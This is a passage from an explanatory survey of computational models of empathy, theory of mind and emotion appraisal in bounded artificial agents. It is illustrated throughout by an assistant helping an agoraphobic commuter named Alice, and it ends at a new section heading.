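# Computational models of empathy and theory of mind in bounded artificial agents

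## Empathy, theory of mind and bounded agents

Computational empathy is the attempt to build machines that can work out what people think and feel, and respond accordingly. *Modeling Empathy* (Yalçın and DiPaola, 2019) lists several things that researchers have called empathy: mimicking someone's movements, catching their mood, worrying about them, consoling them and imagining their thoughts. Theory of mind is the narrower ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and use them to predict or explain what they do. Both matter when designing an artificial agent (a program or robot that takes in information and chooses actions) to help people, because an agent that is wrong about what someone believes or fears can easily make things worse.

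### Alice and the empty bus

Alice has panic disorder and agoraphobia. Crowds can trigger an attack, so she avoids busy restaurants, malls and buses, and she walks to work although the bus would be faster. One bus on her route is crowded, but another that runs nearly the same way is not. Alice believes the second bus is always full, so she avoids it too, while her virtual assistant knows it is nearly empty.

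Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, built a formal model of a helper around this story. A program that cares only about travel time recommends the crowded bus, which Alice cannot bring herself to board. So does a program that assumes she sees the world as it does. Even a helper that knows about her fear gets nowhere by quietly planning on the empty bus, since Alice, going by what she believes, will keep walking. It has to tell her that the bus is empty. (Her walking is perfectly sensible, given her fear and her beliefs. She just lacks one fact.)

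In this story the assistant is the helper and Alice is the recipient. When the helper infers that Alice dreads crowds and thinks the bus is full, it exercises cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person thinks and feels without necessarily feeling anything oneself. This is a broad use of the word "empathy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes someone who infers that a woman is sad from her diagnosis of depression and general knowledge of the illness. Psychologists would count this inference as cognitive empathy, though many people expect empathy to involve knowing "from the inside" how the other person feels.

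Affective empathy means entering a state like another's feeling because the other has that feeling. Suppose a human friend walks with Alice past the crowded stop and feels his own chest tighten. His dread counts as empathy, rather than emotional contagion, only if he has some awareness that it is about her situation. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying lacks this awareness, and a person who panics in a panicking crowd often lacks it too.

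The friend's reaction can also go wrong if he finds Alice's fear so unpleasant that he mostly wants to get away. Psychologists call this personal distress. Her fear caused it, but it is about his own discomfort, which he could relieve by leaving.

Empathic concern means giving weight to another's welfare for its own sake, and it does not require a shared feeling. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) separates feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* they feel. Its best example is an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings for bystanders to share but still arouses their concern. On Batson's account, concern arises when someone sees that another person is in need and already values that person's welfare.

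Concern for another does not seem to depend on seeing oneself in them, either. Batson and three colleagues gave women students a newspaper piece about a volunteer helping "Kayla", who was described as a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy, recover from a badly broken leg. The readers rated the student as most similar to themselves but reported the least concern for her. Their average concern on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson takes this as a sign that concern for strangers grows out of parental care. Self-ratings from one group of students are limited evidence, but they do count against the idea that people care because of similarity. This is relevant to an artificial helper, which would not be very similar to Alice.

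Compassion, finally, is recognising another's suffering together with a motive to relieve it. The fullest definition comes from Strauss, Lever Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *What is Compassion and How Can We Measure it?*, who pooled earlier definitions from psychology and Buddhist thought and proposed five elements:

- recognising suffering;
- understanding that suffering is universal in human experience;
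- feeling empathy for the sufferer and connecting with the distress;
- tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that this arouses, so as to remain open to the person;
- acting, or having the motivation to act, to relieve the suffering.

Compassion differs from empathy mainly because it includes a motive to act, but also because it is restricted to suffering, while one can empathise with joy. Pity involves no inclination to help. Kindness is broader than compassion and includes acts unrelated to suffering, such as remembering a birthday. Tolerance of uncomfortable feelings is listed as part of compassion because a person overwhelmed by someone else's pain turns to managing their own, a reaction called personal distress. Some researchers go further and prefer compassion to shared feeling altogether.

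The five elements are still a proposal. Strauss and colleagues called for tests of it, and the nine existing questionnaires they reviewed scored between 2 and 7 out of 14 for quality. The list is also hard to apply to a machine, because two of the five elements presuppose that the helper has feelings, which is in doubt for a virtual assistant. The shorter definition, recognition plus motive, leaves open whether the helper has feelings.

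The word "sympathy" causes needless confusion in this literature. Philosophers often use it for empathic concern, while Shvo and McIlraith call a helper "sympathetic" when it wrongly assumes that Alice shares its view of the world. A helper could easily have that concern without making that assumption, or the reverse.

### Predicting action from a false belief

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. They called such attributions a theory because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to predict behaviour.

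Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to get bananas. Some bananas hung out of reach overhead, some lay outside the bars, and in two tapes a box was in the way. After each tape, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks.

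Sarah's performance is impressive, but it's unclear what she understood. Perhaps she inferred that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, or perhaps she completed a familiar sequence. She may also have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she herself would do. Premack and Woodruff called this last explanation "empathy", and later writers discuss it as simulation. They proposed testing for it by changing the actor. If the change makes no difference to the animal, it is consulting only itself. The distinction matters for Alice because a helper that has no fear of crowds and asks what it would do itself will choose the first bus that comes.

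A more basic worry, which Bloom and German (2000) credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett among others, is that an observer can often predict what somebody will do without thinking about their mind. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is looking for food, the basket is a good guess simply because the chocolate is there. A person with true beliefs acts as the facts would suggest, so correct predictions about them are very little evidence that the observer is tracking beliefs. To test for that, an experimenter needs a case in which the person believes something false.

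According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists answered "no" to the chimpanzee question and set it aside for a time, while researchers on child development took it up. In *Beliefs about beliefs*, Wimmer and Perner (1983) designed the kind of case needed to address Dennett's point. A child sees a character put an object in one place and leave, and then sees somebody move the object while the character is away. The child is asked where the character will look on returning. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57 per cent of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86 per cent of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

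The best-known version of this false-belief test comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) and uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. The experimenter first checks that the child knows which doll is which. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne hides it in her box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the belief question: where will Sally look for her marble? The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to ensure that a wrong answer to the belief question isn't just a lapse of attention or memory. The test is then repeated with the marble hidden in the experimenter's pocket. Of 27 typically developing preschool children, with an average age of about four and a half, 23 passed both times.

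The right answer is the basket, although the child knows the marble isn't there. Sally didn't see Anne move the marble, so she still believes it is in the basket and will look for it there. A child who considers only where the marble really is will point to the box. If Anne had left the marble alone, both ways of thinking would have led to the basket, and the experimenter couldn't have told which one the child used.

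*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies and found that children's performance on false-belief tasks rises from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, in various countries and across many variations of the task. Three-year-olds score below chance because they tend to pick the object's real location. If they were merely confused, they would guess, and would be right about half the time when there are two places to choose from.

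Alice's commute is a false-belief test that also involves a fear. Alice hates crowds and wrongly believes that the second bus is crowded, so she won't take it to work tomorrow. A helper that knows she hates crowds, but reasons from the fact that the bus is empty, will predict that she takes it.

Wimmer and Perner held that a child has to represent explicitly that the other person's belief is wrong, relative to what the child knows, to get such cases right. For an artificial agent, an explicit representation of another's mental state is a separate data structure, such as a formula or a probability distribution, that the agent can inspect and reason with. In the simplest case, the helper stores "the bus is empty" as its own belief and "the bus is full" as Alice's.

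Passing the test does not require goodwill, however. Wimmer and Perner then told the children that the character wanted either to inform a friend about the object or to deceive a rival. Children who had answered the belief question correctly also predicted where he would send the friend or the rival correctly 85 per cent of the time. They used the same attributed belief to predict both help and deceit.

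### Agents with limits

A helper that understands Alice still has to choose what to do, usually without being sure of the facts. The standard rule is to pick the action with the highest expected value. For each action, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

EV(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × V(outcome)

As an invented example, suppose that taking an empty bus saves Alice 20 minutes of walking, and that a panic attack on a full bus is as bad for her as 300 extra minutes. The helper is 90 per cent sure that the second bus will be empty today. If it tells her so and she boards, the expected value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300, or −12. Saying nothing has a value of 0, so the helper should keep quiet or, better, check the bus first. It would have to be more than about 94 per cent sure for speaking up to have a positive expected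 value. A helper that didn't know about her fear, and counted a full bus as a nuisance equal to 5 minutes, would calculate +17.5 from the same odds and tell her the bus will be empty.

That sum uses Alice's values, but the helper could use its own instead. One way to build concern into the calculation is an other-regarding weight, λ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much another's outcome counts in the agent's own choice. At λ = 0, the helper may understand Alice completely and still be indifferent to what happens to her.

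Many artificial agents get their values from a reward, a number that the designers' code gives the agent after it acts. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It will learn to track what another person believes if doing so earns more reward, whatever the designers have chosen to reward.

Expected value is harder to calculate when an agent has to consider everything that might matter than when there are only two outcomes. The economist Herbert Simon raised this problem with "economic man", the ideally rational chooser of economic theory. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) wanted to replace him with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. This was later called bounded rationality, a term that now covers a wide range of accounts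 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, names two limits, on knowledge and on computation. A bounded agent therefore sees only part of the world and has limited time, memory and computing power.

Both limits matter when an agent has to understand another mind. The helper can see that Alice is walking, but it can't see why. She may think the second bus is full, she may never have heard of it, or she may like the exercise. The first two reasons call for different responses, and the last calls for none. Shvo and McIlraith argue that an assistive agent should stay uncertain about the other person's values and beliefs, but their own computations avoid the problem by assuming an omniscient helper.

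Modelling what Alice believes can take a lot of computation, since thirty yes-or-no questions about her beliefs already allow more than a billion combinations of answers. Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Alice may have a view of what the helper thinks of her, and the helper may have a view of that. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four such steps are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

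### The argument in four premises

Anyone who hopes to get a compassionate agent out of explicit models of other minds needs four things to be true:

1. An agent can represent another's beliefs and feelings explicitly.
2. A bounded agent can afford to do so well enough.
3. Such understanding leads to concern for the other.
4. Concern with limited information leads to acts that help.

Any one of these could fail even if the others held. A logic might capture Alice's belief about the bus but lack a good way to express her dread of it. A model rich enough for both might take so long to compute its advice that she would already have missed the morning bus. Understanding does not seem to lead reliably to concern, since Batson points to chess players and negotiators who take an opponent's perspective in order to beat them, and Shvo and McIlraith warn that empathy can serve manipulation. A helper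 that cares a great deal about Alice but is wrong about today's passengers could give her advice that leads to a panic attack.

Whether an agent that met all four conditions would have empathy is a separate question. Shvo and McIlraith set a practical standard that does not mention feeling. For a given task, the helper is empathetic enough if its model of Alice leads it to the same best plans that she would make herself. The primatologist Frans de Waal, by contrast, wrote in a reply to Batson that nobody would call a reaction empathy without an emotional component, however cognitively advanced it was. His example was the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who understood very well what people wanted and used it to exploit them. But Madoff lacked concern as well as shared feeling, so his case does not settle whether a helper that has concern but feels nothing would have empathy.

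## Representing what another agent believes

An agent helping Alice needs a way to represent her belief that the second bus is full separately from its own belief that the bus is nearly empty. It can represent her belief as a logical formula or as a probability distribution over possible states of the world. The distribution can also show how sure she is that the bus is full, such as 95 per cent or only 60. Logic is easier to read, and Shvo and McIlraith built their helper agent on it.

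### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, adds one operator to ordinary logic: "agent i believes that". B(Alice, full) means that Alice believes the bus is full. Whatever comes after the comma can be any formula, including another belief, so three lines capture the situation:

- ¬full (the bus is not full)
- B(helper, ¬full)
- B(helper, B(Alice, full))

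Logicians define the belief operator using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A Kripke model has a set of worlds, a list of what is true in each, and a set of arrows for each agent. An agent's arrows lead from each world to the worlds she considers possible when she is in it. In any given world, she believes whatever is true in all the worlds her arrows reach from there.

Two worlds are enough to represent Alice's false belief. The bus is not full in w1, the actual world, but it is full in w2. Alice's only arrow from w1 leads to w2, so she believes that the bus is full. She is wrong because the actual world is not among those she considers possible. The helper's arrow from w1 leads back to w1, and Alice's arrow from there leads to w2, where the bus is full. The helper therefore believes that Alice believes the bus is full.

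The helper's arrow from w2 determines what Alice thinks the helper believes. If the arrow leads back to w2, Alice assumes that the helper agrees with her, and hearing that the bus is empty will surprise her. If it leads to w1, she already expects the helper to recommend the bus and has already decided that the helper is mistaken. The same message may well need more support in the second case.

The arrows also distinguish a false belief from ignorance. If Alice had arrows to both worlds, she would believe neither that the bus is full nor that it isn't.

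Shvo and McIlraith chose an operator for belief rather than knowledge because nobody can know something false. They use a standard system called KD45, which makes four assumptions about agents: they believe whatever follows from their beliefs, they never believe both a statement and its negation, they believe that they have the beliefs they have, and they believe that they lack the beliefs they lack. The first assumption is demanding for a bounded agent. Alice might believe that the second bus leaves the depot empty and that hardly anyone boards before her stop, without connecting the two. In KD45 she would already believe that the bus has plenty of room, so another agent would not need to tell her.

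### Planning from Alice's point of view

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In epistemic planning, the actions can change beliefs as well as facts. For example, riding the bus moves Alice to work, while telling her that the bus is empty changes what she believes without moving anyone.

Shvo and McIlraith define a multi-agent epistemic planning problem by listing the basic facts, the actions, the agents, what holds at the start and what must hold at the end. Each action has a precondition and some effects. An agent can also take sensing actions, such as looking into the bus, and the next steps of the plan may depend on what it sees. A solution is therefore a tree of actions in which every branch ends at the goal.

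An *empathetic* planning problem has the same parts, except that the goal is the helper's estimate of the recipient's goal. In Alice's case, the helper starts with these beliefs:

- Alice is at home.
- The second bus runs between her home and her work.
- The second bus is not crowded.
- Alice believes that the second bus is crowded.

Her goal is to be at work.

To reason as Alice would, the helper uses an operation called projection, which removes "Alice believes that" from the front of a formula. "Alice believes that the bus is crowded" becomes "the bus is crowded", and formulas that don't begin this way are discarded. The helper applies projection to everything that follows from its starting beliefs and to the preconditions and effects of the actions. Because any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, a working program uses only the relevant ones. In the resulting planning problem,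 it is a fact that the second bus is crowded. The best plan for this problem is to walk, which is what Alice does.

Projection gives Shvo and McIlraith their practical standard of empathy. Let Π*(projected) be the set of best plans that the helper finds when it reasons as Alice, and Π*(Alice) the set of best plans that Alice could find herself, with her actual beliefs and abilities. The helper is "selectively task-empathetic" towards her, for this task, if and only if

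Π*(projected) = Π*(Alice)

The equation compares sets of plans, so a helper can meet the standard while being wrong about Alice's beliefs. Suppose one helper thinks Alice believes the bus is full, and another thinks she has never heard of the bus. Both predict that she will walk, so both meet the standard. But the second helper might only tell her that the bus exists, which she already knows, so she would keep walking. A helper also can't normally check whether it has met the standard, because it has no access to Alice's true model.

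When the helper plans for Alice using everything it knows, it finds the better plan, which is to tell her about the empty bus and have her take it. Her fear is represented only as a restriction on which buses she can board, so the model can't represent slight unease about a half-full one. Her other preferences are represented by the cost of a plan, which the computations measure as its number of actions. A walk encoded as one action would have a lower cost than telling her and riding, which take two, so whoever encodes the story has to divide the walk into more steps.

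Shvo and McIlraith ran their problems through an existing epistemic planner and showed the results to 40 people aged 18 to 65, recruited online. Each person read 12 short scenarios about Alice and her virtual assistant. In one, Alice is on a bus going uptown but believes it is going downtown, and the assistant suggests that she change. In another, her 91-year-old grandmother Rose can't hear her but is ashamed to ask people to speak up, so the assistant discreetly messages Alice to suggest that she speak louder. The assistant was empathetic in nine scenarios. In the other three, it assumed that Alice shared its model of the world and, for instance, sent her to a crowded bus.

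Participants rated two statements on a five-point scale. For the empathetic assistant, 87 per cent agreed that it had taken Alice's perspective, and 82 per cent agreed that they would find it helpful if they were Alice. Its average rating for perspective-taking was 4.21, against 1.72 for the other assistant. The difference is large, but the comparison was weak because the other assistant recommended a crowded bus to someone with agoraphobia. The participants were also imagining being Alice, and the researchers had typed her beliefs into the program. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that plans based on a correct model of someone look considerate to onlookers. Shvo and McIlraith mostly set aside the problem of how a helper could arrive at a correct model. They took Alice's preferences as given and suggested that the helper could learn her goal by asking her or by watching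 what she does.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts from what people do. People plan their actions based on their beliefs and desires. An observer sees the actions and has to infer the beliefs and desires behind them, much as the visual system infers objects from the image they produce. Many combinations of belief and desire could produce the same action, so the observer needs prior assumptions about which are likely.

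Bayes' rule combines those assumptions with the evidence by multiplying each explanation's prior probability (how likely it was beforehand) by its likelihood (how probable the observed behaviour would be if the explanation were true). It then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the helper sees Alice stop, read the timetable and walk on. It considers three explanations, with invented numbers:

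| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She fears crowds and thinks the bus is full | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| She likes walking | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| She does not know the bus | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.29, so the explanation with a product of 0.18 has a probability of 0.18 / 0.29, or about 0.62. Liking walking was the most probable explanation beforehand, but it becomes the least probable because people who are happy to walk seldom stop to read timetables. The helper can act without settling on one explanation. If it tells Alice that there is a second bus and that it's nearly empty, the message would be relevant under two of the three explanations, which together have a probability of 0.83.

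The result depends heavily on the priors. With a stranger, the helper might start with probabilities of 0.05 for the fear, 0.75 for liking walking and 0.20 for not knowing about the bus. The same behaviour would then raise the fear to only 0.18, and liking walking would remain the most likely explanation at 0.45.

In a full model, nobody types in the likelihoods. The program works out how good each action would be for a person with given beliefs and desires, and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better one:

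P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β sets how reliably agents choose the option worth most to them. If Alice can only walk or take the bus, and walking is worth one unit more to her, she walks half the time at β = 0, 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 92 per cent at β = 2.5.

The 2009 model assumed that people see everything around them, so it could not represent false beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented a model that infers beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reported the fullest test of this approach.

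In one experiment, people watch on a screen as a hungry student looks for food on a campus that three trucks visit: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. There are only two parking spots. From his office the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers infer from his path both that he wanted Mexican food most and that he wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears.

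The model reaches the same conclusion by multiplying four terms:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B1, D) × Pr(B1 | P, B0) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B0, D, S)

Here S is the situation, P is what the student sees, D is his desires and A is his action. B0 and B1 are his beliefs before and after looking, and B is the pair. From right to left, the terms are the prior, the chance that he sees P from where he stands, the chance that he changes his beliefs accordingly, and the chance that he then takes action A. The step from B0 to B1 matters for Alice too. If she didn't know the bus before she read the timetable, she does now, though she still doesn't know how full it is.

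In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 such scenes and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw only a person's path and his order of preference, and worked out where three food carts stood. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

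| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| People's beliefs always match the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model without false beliefs fails, as expected, to predict what people say about beliefs, but it also does worse on desires. A helper would misjudge Alice's desires in the same way. If it wrongly assumes she knows the bus is empty and then sees her walk past it, it has little choice but to conclude that she likes walking.

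In the first experiment, the movement cues predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model, using ten weights that the researchers had fitted to people's answers. In the second experiment, the cues needed 48 new weights and still did much worse than the full model. The evidence for modelling minds therefore comes more from the desire ratings and the second experiment than from the first experiment's belief ratings.

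All of these figures measure agreement with human observers. The student is a triangle on a screen, so he has no real preference to check the model's inferences against. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others to be more rational than they are, and a model that copies human judgement would copy that mistake. Alice's fear is easy to include as a large penalty for being in a crowd, but the effect of panic on her planning is harder to represent. If she freezes at the stop and lets three suitable buses go by, the model can treat this as a random slip or as a sign that she didn't want to go anywhere, but both explanations are wrong.

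### Explanations that nobody listed

Perhaps Alice stops, reads the timetable, remembers that she has lost her bus pass and walks on. That would explain her behaviour very well, but it isn't in the helper's table, so its prior is zero and its posterior is zero too. The posteriors of the listed explanations must add up to 1, so the helper will still be 62 per cent confident that she thinks the bus is full. A modeller could reserve some probability for "something else", but would then have to say how likely Alice is to walk on for a reason that nobody has described.

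In a closed setting, a model can consider every belief another agent might hold. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes a game in which one of several wizards holds an amulet, and its model goes through every combination of goal and belief. Everyday situations don't provide a list of possible goals and beliefs to go through.

Some recent systems use a language model to list the possible mental states. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), the model proposes possible intentions for the other party, typically three to five, from a description of the situation. Bayes' rule then updates their probabilities as the conversation continues. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of which mental variables matter for a given question and how they depend on each other, and revises that choice if necessary.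 A language model may well propose an explanation such as a lost bus pass, which makes this approach a real improvement on a table written in advance. But if it doesn't, updating the probabilities of the original three to five intentions won't add that explanation later.

A language model can also supply the likelihoods. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses one for a robot that builds things with a person. The language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did. The modeller doesn't have to write a planner for every task, but the method still needs a source of candidate goals.

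### Models inside models

Unlike the student with the food trucks, who never notices that anyone is watching him, Alice hears what her assistant tells her and forms a view of the assistant. A helper may therefore need to model someone who is also modelling the helper.

Models of another agent's beliefs usually start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that acts without seeing everything. It specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their effects, what the agent can observe and how reliably, and the agent's rewards. The agent assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities with every observation. Baker and colleagues describe their student this way.

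*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) illustrates it with a game in which one door hides a prize and another hides a tiger. The player gains 10 points for opening the door to the prize and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger. She can also listen for growls, which loses her 1 point and misleads her 15 per cent of the time. With a single move left, opening a door beats listening only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that it hides the prize, since at 90 per cent her expected score is 10 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −1, the same as for listening. The helper faces a similar decision about whether to tell Alice that the bus will be empty.

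If a second player also opens doors, the first player in an ordinary POMDP can treat him only as noise that makes old growls less informative. In an *interactive* POMDP, each state combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent, and the player updates her view of both. One kind of model, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a type, consists of the other agent's beliefs and a "frame", which holds everything else, such as his actions, senses and rewards. Alice's 95 per cent confidence that the bus is full is part of her beliefs, and her hatred of crowds is part of her frame. Telling her about the bus changes her beliefs but not her frame.

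Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also allow simpler models without beliefs or desires. A helper could just record that Alice has walked on 19 of the last 20 mornings and predict that she will walk tomorrow. It would usually be right. But the helper couldn't tell from that record that telling her about the empty bus might make a difference. The best argument for having a helper represent beliefs explicitly is probably that it can then work out what could change Alice's behavior, even when it doesn't need her beliefs to predict that behavior.

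A type can contain beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and so on without end, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define versions that stop at a fixed depth. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that even these soon require a great deal of computation to solve.

Sometimes two levels are clearly necessary. A robot that has to make its destination obvious to a bystander must model how the bystander interprets its movements. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) covers this problem. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives another example. Zoe runs into Ali at a bar and infers that he probably works nearby. To meet him again the next day, she picks a bar near where she now thinks he works. Her choice depends on an inference about how he chooses, which no single Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them)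 can represent. Representing it requires a language in which one agent's reasoning can contain another's.

Pynadath and Marsella (2005) implement such nesting in PsychSim, a simulation platform described in *PsychSim: Modeling Theory of Mind with Decision-Theoretic Agents*. Each PsychSim agent has a complete decision model of itself and of every other agent. To choose an action, it simulates how the others would respond to each of its options. In *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021) use the platform to argue that any theory of mind must provide at least a way to infer beliefs from observations, a way to predict behaviour from those beliefs, and a way to handle beliefs about beliefs.

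PsychSim agents don't model others in full detail. According to Gurney and colleagues, a designer can simplify an agent's model of another by removing variables that have little or no influence on the modelling agent's own utility. This is sensible engineering, but it can leave a helper with a poorer model of a person because that person's feelings don't affect its utility. If Alice's distress doesn't affect the helper's utility, and she will walk whether or not she is afraid, a designer would naturally leave her fear out of the model.

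A PsychSim agent also interprets all behaviour as an attempt to maximise some utility. If Alice walks purely out of habit, the agent will still choose the candidate model whose goal best explains her walking.

Logic has an advantage over Bayesian models in representing beliefs about beliefs. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who believes that the morning star is less beautiful than the evening star, and much less beautiful than Julie wants him to think she is. They leave open whether Bayesian models could ever handle such a thought. A logician can nest beliefs by adding another belief operator, B, although Julie's wish would need an operator of its own. However, logic has no good way to express degrees of belief, such as Alice being fairly sure of something.

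### A definition of machine theory of mind

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers a definition broad enough for both approaches. It has two mappings:

f: agents × environments → models

m: environments → insights

The first function, f, takes an agent in its surroundings and produces a model of that agent, m. The model then takes a scene and returns "insights" about the agent, such as what it intends, feels or will do next. For example, f would build a model of Alice from many mornings with her. Given today's scene, that model might return that she is uneasy, thinks the bus is full and will walk. Cuzzolin deliberately leaves the form of the insights open, so they could be formulas or probabilities.

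The definition sets no standard for how good the insights must be, so a program that returns "will walk" for every passer-by fits it. Under the stricter principles that accompany the definition, a machine theory of mind should, among other things, keep learning from experience, represent its own uncertainty and look for evidence when it can't decide between explanations. An omniscient helper like the one in Shvo and McIlraith's computations leaves out much of the problem these principles describe. Bayesian models handle uncertainty well, but Cuzzolin finds that few or none of them also learn continually.

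Cuzzolin also describes LaBToM, a system that combines the two approaches. It translates ordinary sentences about what somebody believes into logic-like formulas, then evaluates them with the kind of backward reasoning that Baker and colleagues use. This partly answers the question about Harold and Julie, at least for beliefs that people can put into a sentence.

How a model should obtain the recipient's goals is still unclear. In empathetic planning, the helper starts with an estimate of the goal. Bayesian models infer desires, but only from a range of options the modeller has specified, and Baker and colleagues assume that desires stay the same during an episode. Watching for longer may not help much, since Alice could walk past the bus every day for a year because she likes walking or because she is afraid.

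Cuzzolin's principle of looking for evidence suggests a simpler method, which is to ask. If a friend is tapping nervously on the table, you may not know whether he is bored or worried, so you ask him. The helper could likewise ask Alice why she doesn't take the second bus. If she said "I would if it weren't always packed", the helper would learn both her belief and her preference. "I've lost my pass" would add an explanation the helper hadn't listed.

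## Representing what another agent feels

When Alice tells her assistant that she would take the second bus if it weren't always packed, the assistant can infer one of her beliefs and one of her preferences. It still can't tell how she would feel if she boarded and found the bus half full. It could try to infer this from her facial expression, as a lot of software does.

Suppose Alice steps off the bus smiling. She may be relieved that the ride is over or triumphant that she managed it. The assistant could suggest the same bus tomorrow if she is triumphant, but should probably let her walk for a few days if she is only relieved. Her smile can be the same in both cases because the difference lies in what she wanted and expected. An assistant deciding at breakfast whether to recommend the bus can't use her expression either, because she hasn't yet had the feeling it needs to predict.

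### From goals and expectations to emotions

According to appraisal theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s, emotions result from how a person evaluates an event against their goals and expectations. This explains why one event can evoke different emotions in different people, or in the same person on different days. These evaluations, called appraisals, typically cover whether the person got what they wanted, who caused the event and with what intention, whether the person could have influenced it, and how likely it was.

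The version that programmers have used most comes from Ortony, Clore and Collins, in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, first published in 1988 and often called the OCC model after their initials. They rejected facial expressions, bodily feelings and behaviour as ways of telling emotions apart, calling them "insufficiently diagnostic". Their scheme starts from what the person is reacting to, which can be an event, somebody's action or an object. People are pleased or displeased by events, approve or disapprove of actions, and like or dislike objects. Further conditions then separate the emotions within each group. Some of the rules look like this when applied to Alice:

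| Emotion | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | An undesirable event may happen | Alice thinks the bus may be full |
| Relief | A feared event does not happen | The bus arrives nearly empty |
| Fears confirmed | A feared event happens | The bus arrives full |
| Disappointment | A hoped-for event does not happen | The empty bus breaks down |
| Pride | She approves of her own action | She boarded although she was afraid |
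| Anger | She disapproves of someone's action and dislikes its result | The assistant promised an empty bus without checking |
| Pity | An event is bad for someone else, and this displeases her | Another passenger has a panic attack |

The rule for pity applies only to someone already displeased by another's misfortune. A person pleased by it gloats instead, so the scheme can describe concern but does not produce it.

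The scheme also covers how strong an emotion is. In the case of fear, an undesirable prospect creates a *potential* for fear, and the person feels afraid only if the potential is above a threshold:

fear potential = f(undesirability, likelihood, general factors)

fear intensity = fear potential − threshold, or 0 if that is negative

The general factors include how aroused the person already is. In an invented example without those factors, f multiplies the other two. A crowded bus is undesirable to degree 10 for Alice, and her threshold is 4. While she is 95 per cent sure that the bus is full, her fear potential is 9.5 and the intensity of her fear is 9.5 − 4 = 5.5. If the assistant persuades her that the chance is only 10 per cent, the potential drops to 1 and she feels no fear, although she hates crowds as much as before. After a bad night, her threshold might be only 0.5, and the same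 10 per cent chance would leave her slightly afraid.

A programmer who wants to use these rules has to choose f and fill other gaps. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Emotions* (2008), translated the scheme into a language for specifying software agents and found several unspecified details and implicit assumptions. Exposing such gaps is a good reason to formalise a psychological theory, even for someone who doesn't want to build the agent.

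Ortony and his co-authors list 22 types of emotion in the first edition and 24 in the second, and they call the point at which they stopped "somewhat arbitrary". In the second edition, they also drop the idea that emotions exist in advance, ready to be triggered by the right conditions. They now compare emotions to thoughts, which people construct as they go, often without noticing.

### What a game-show player will feel

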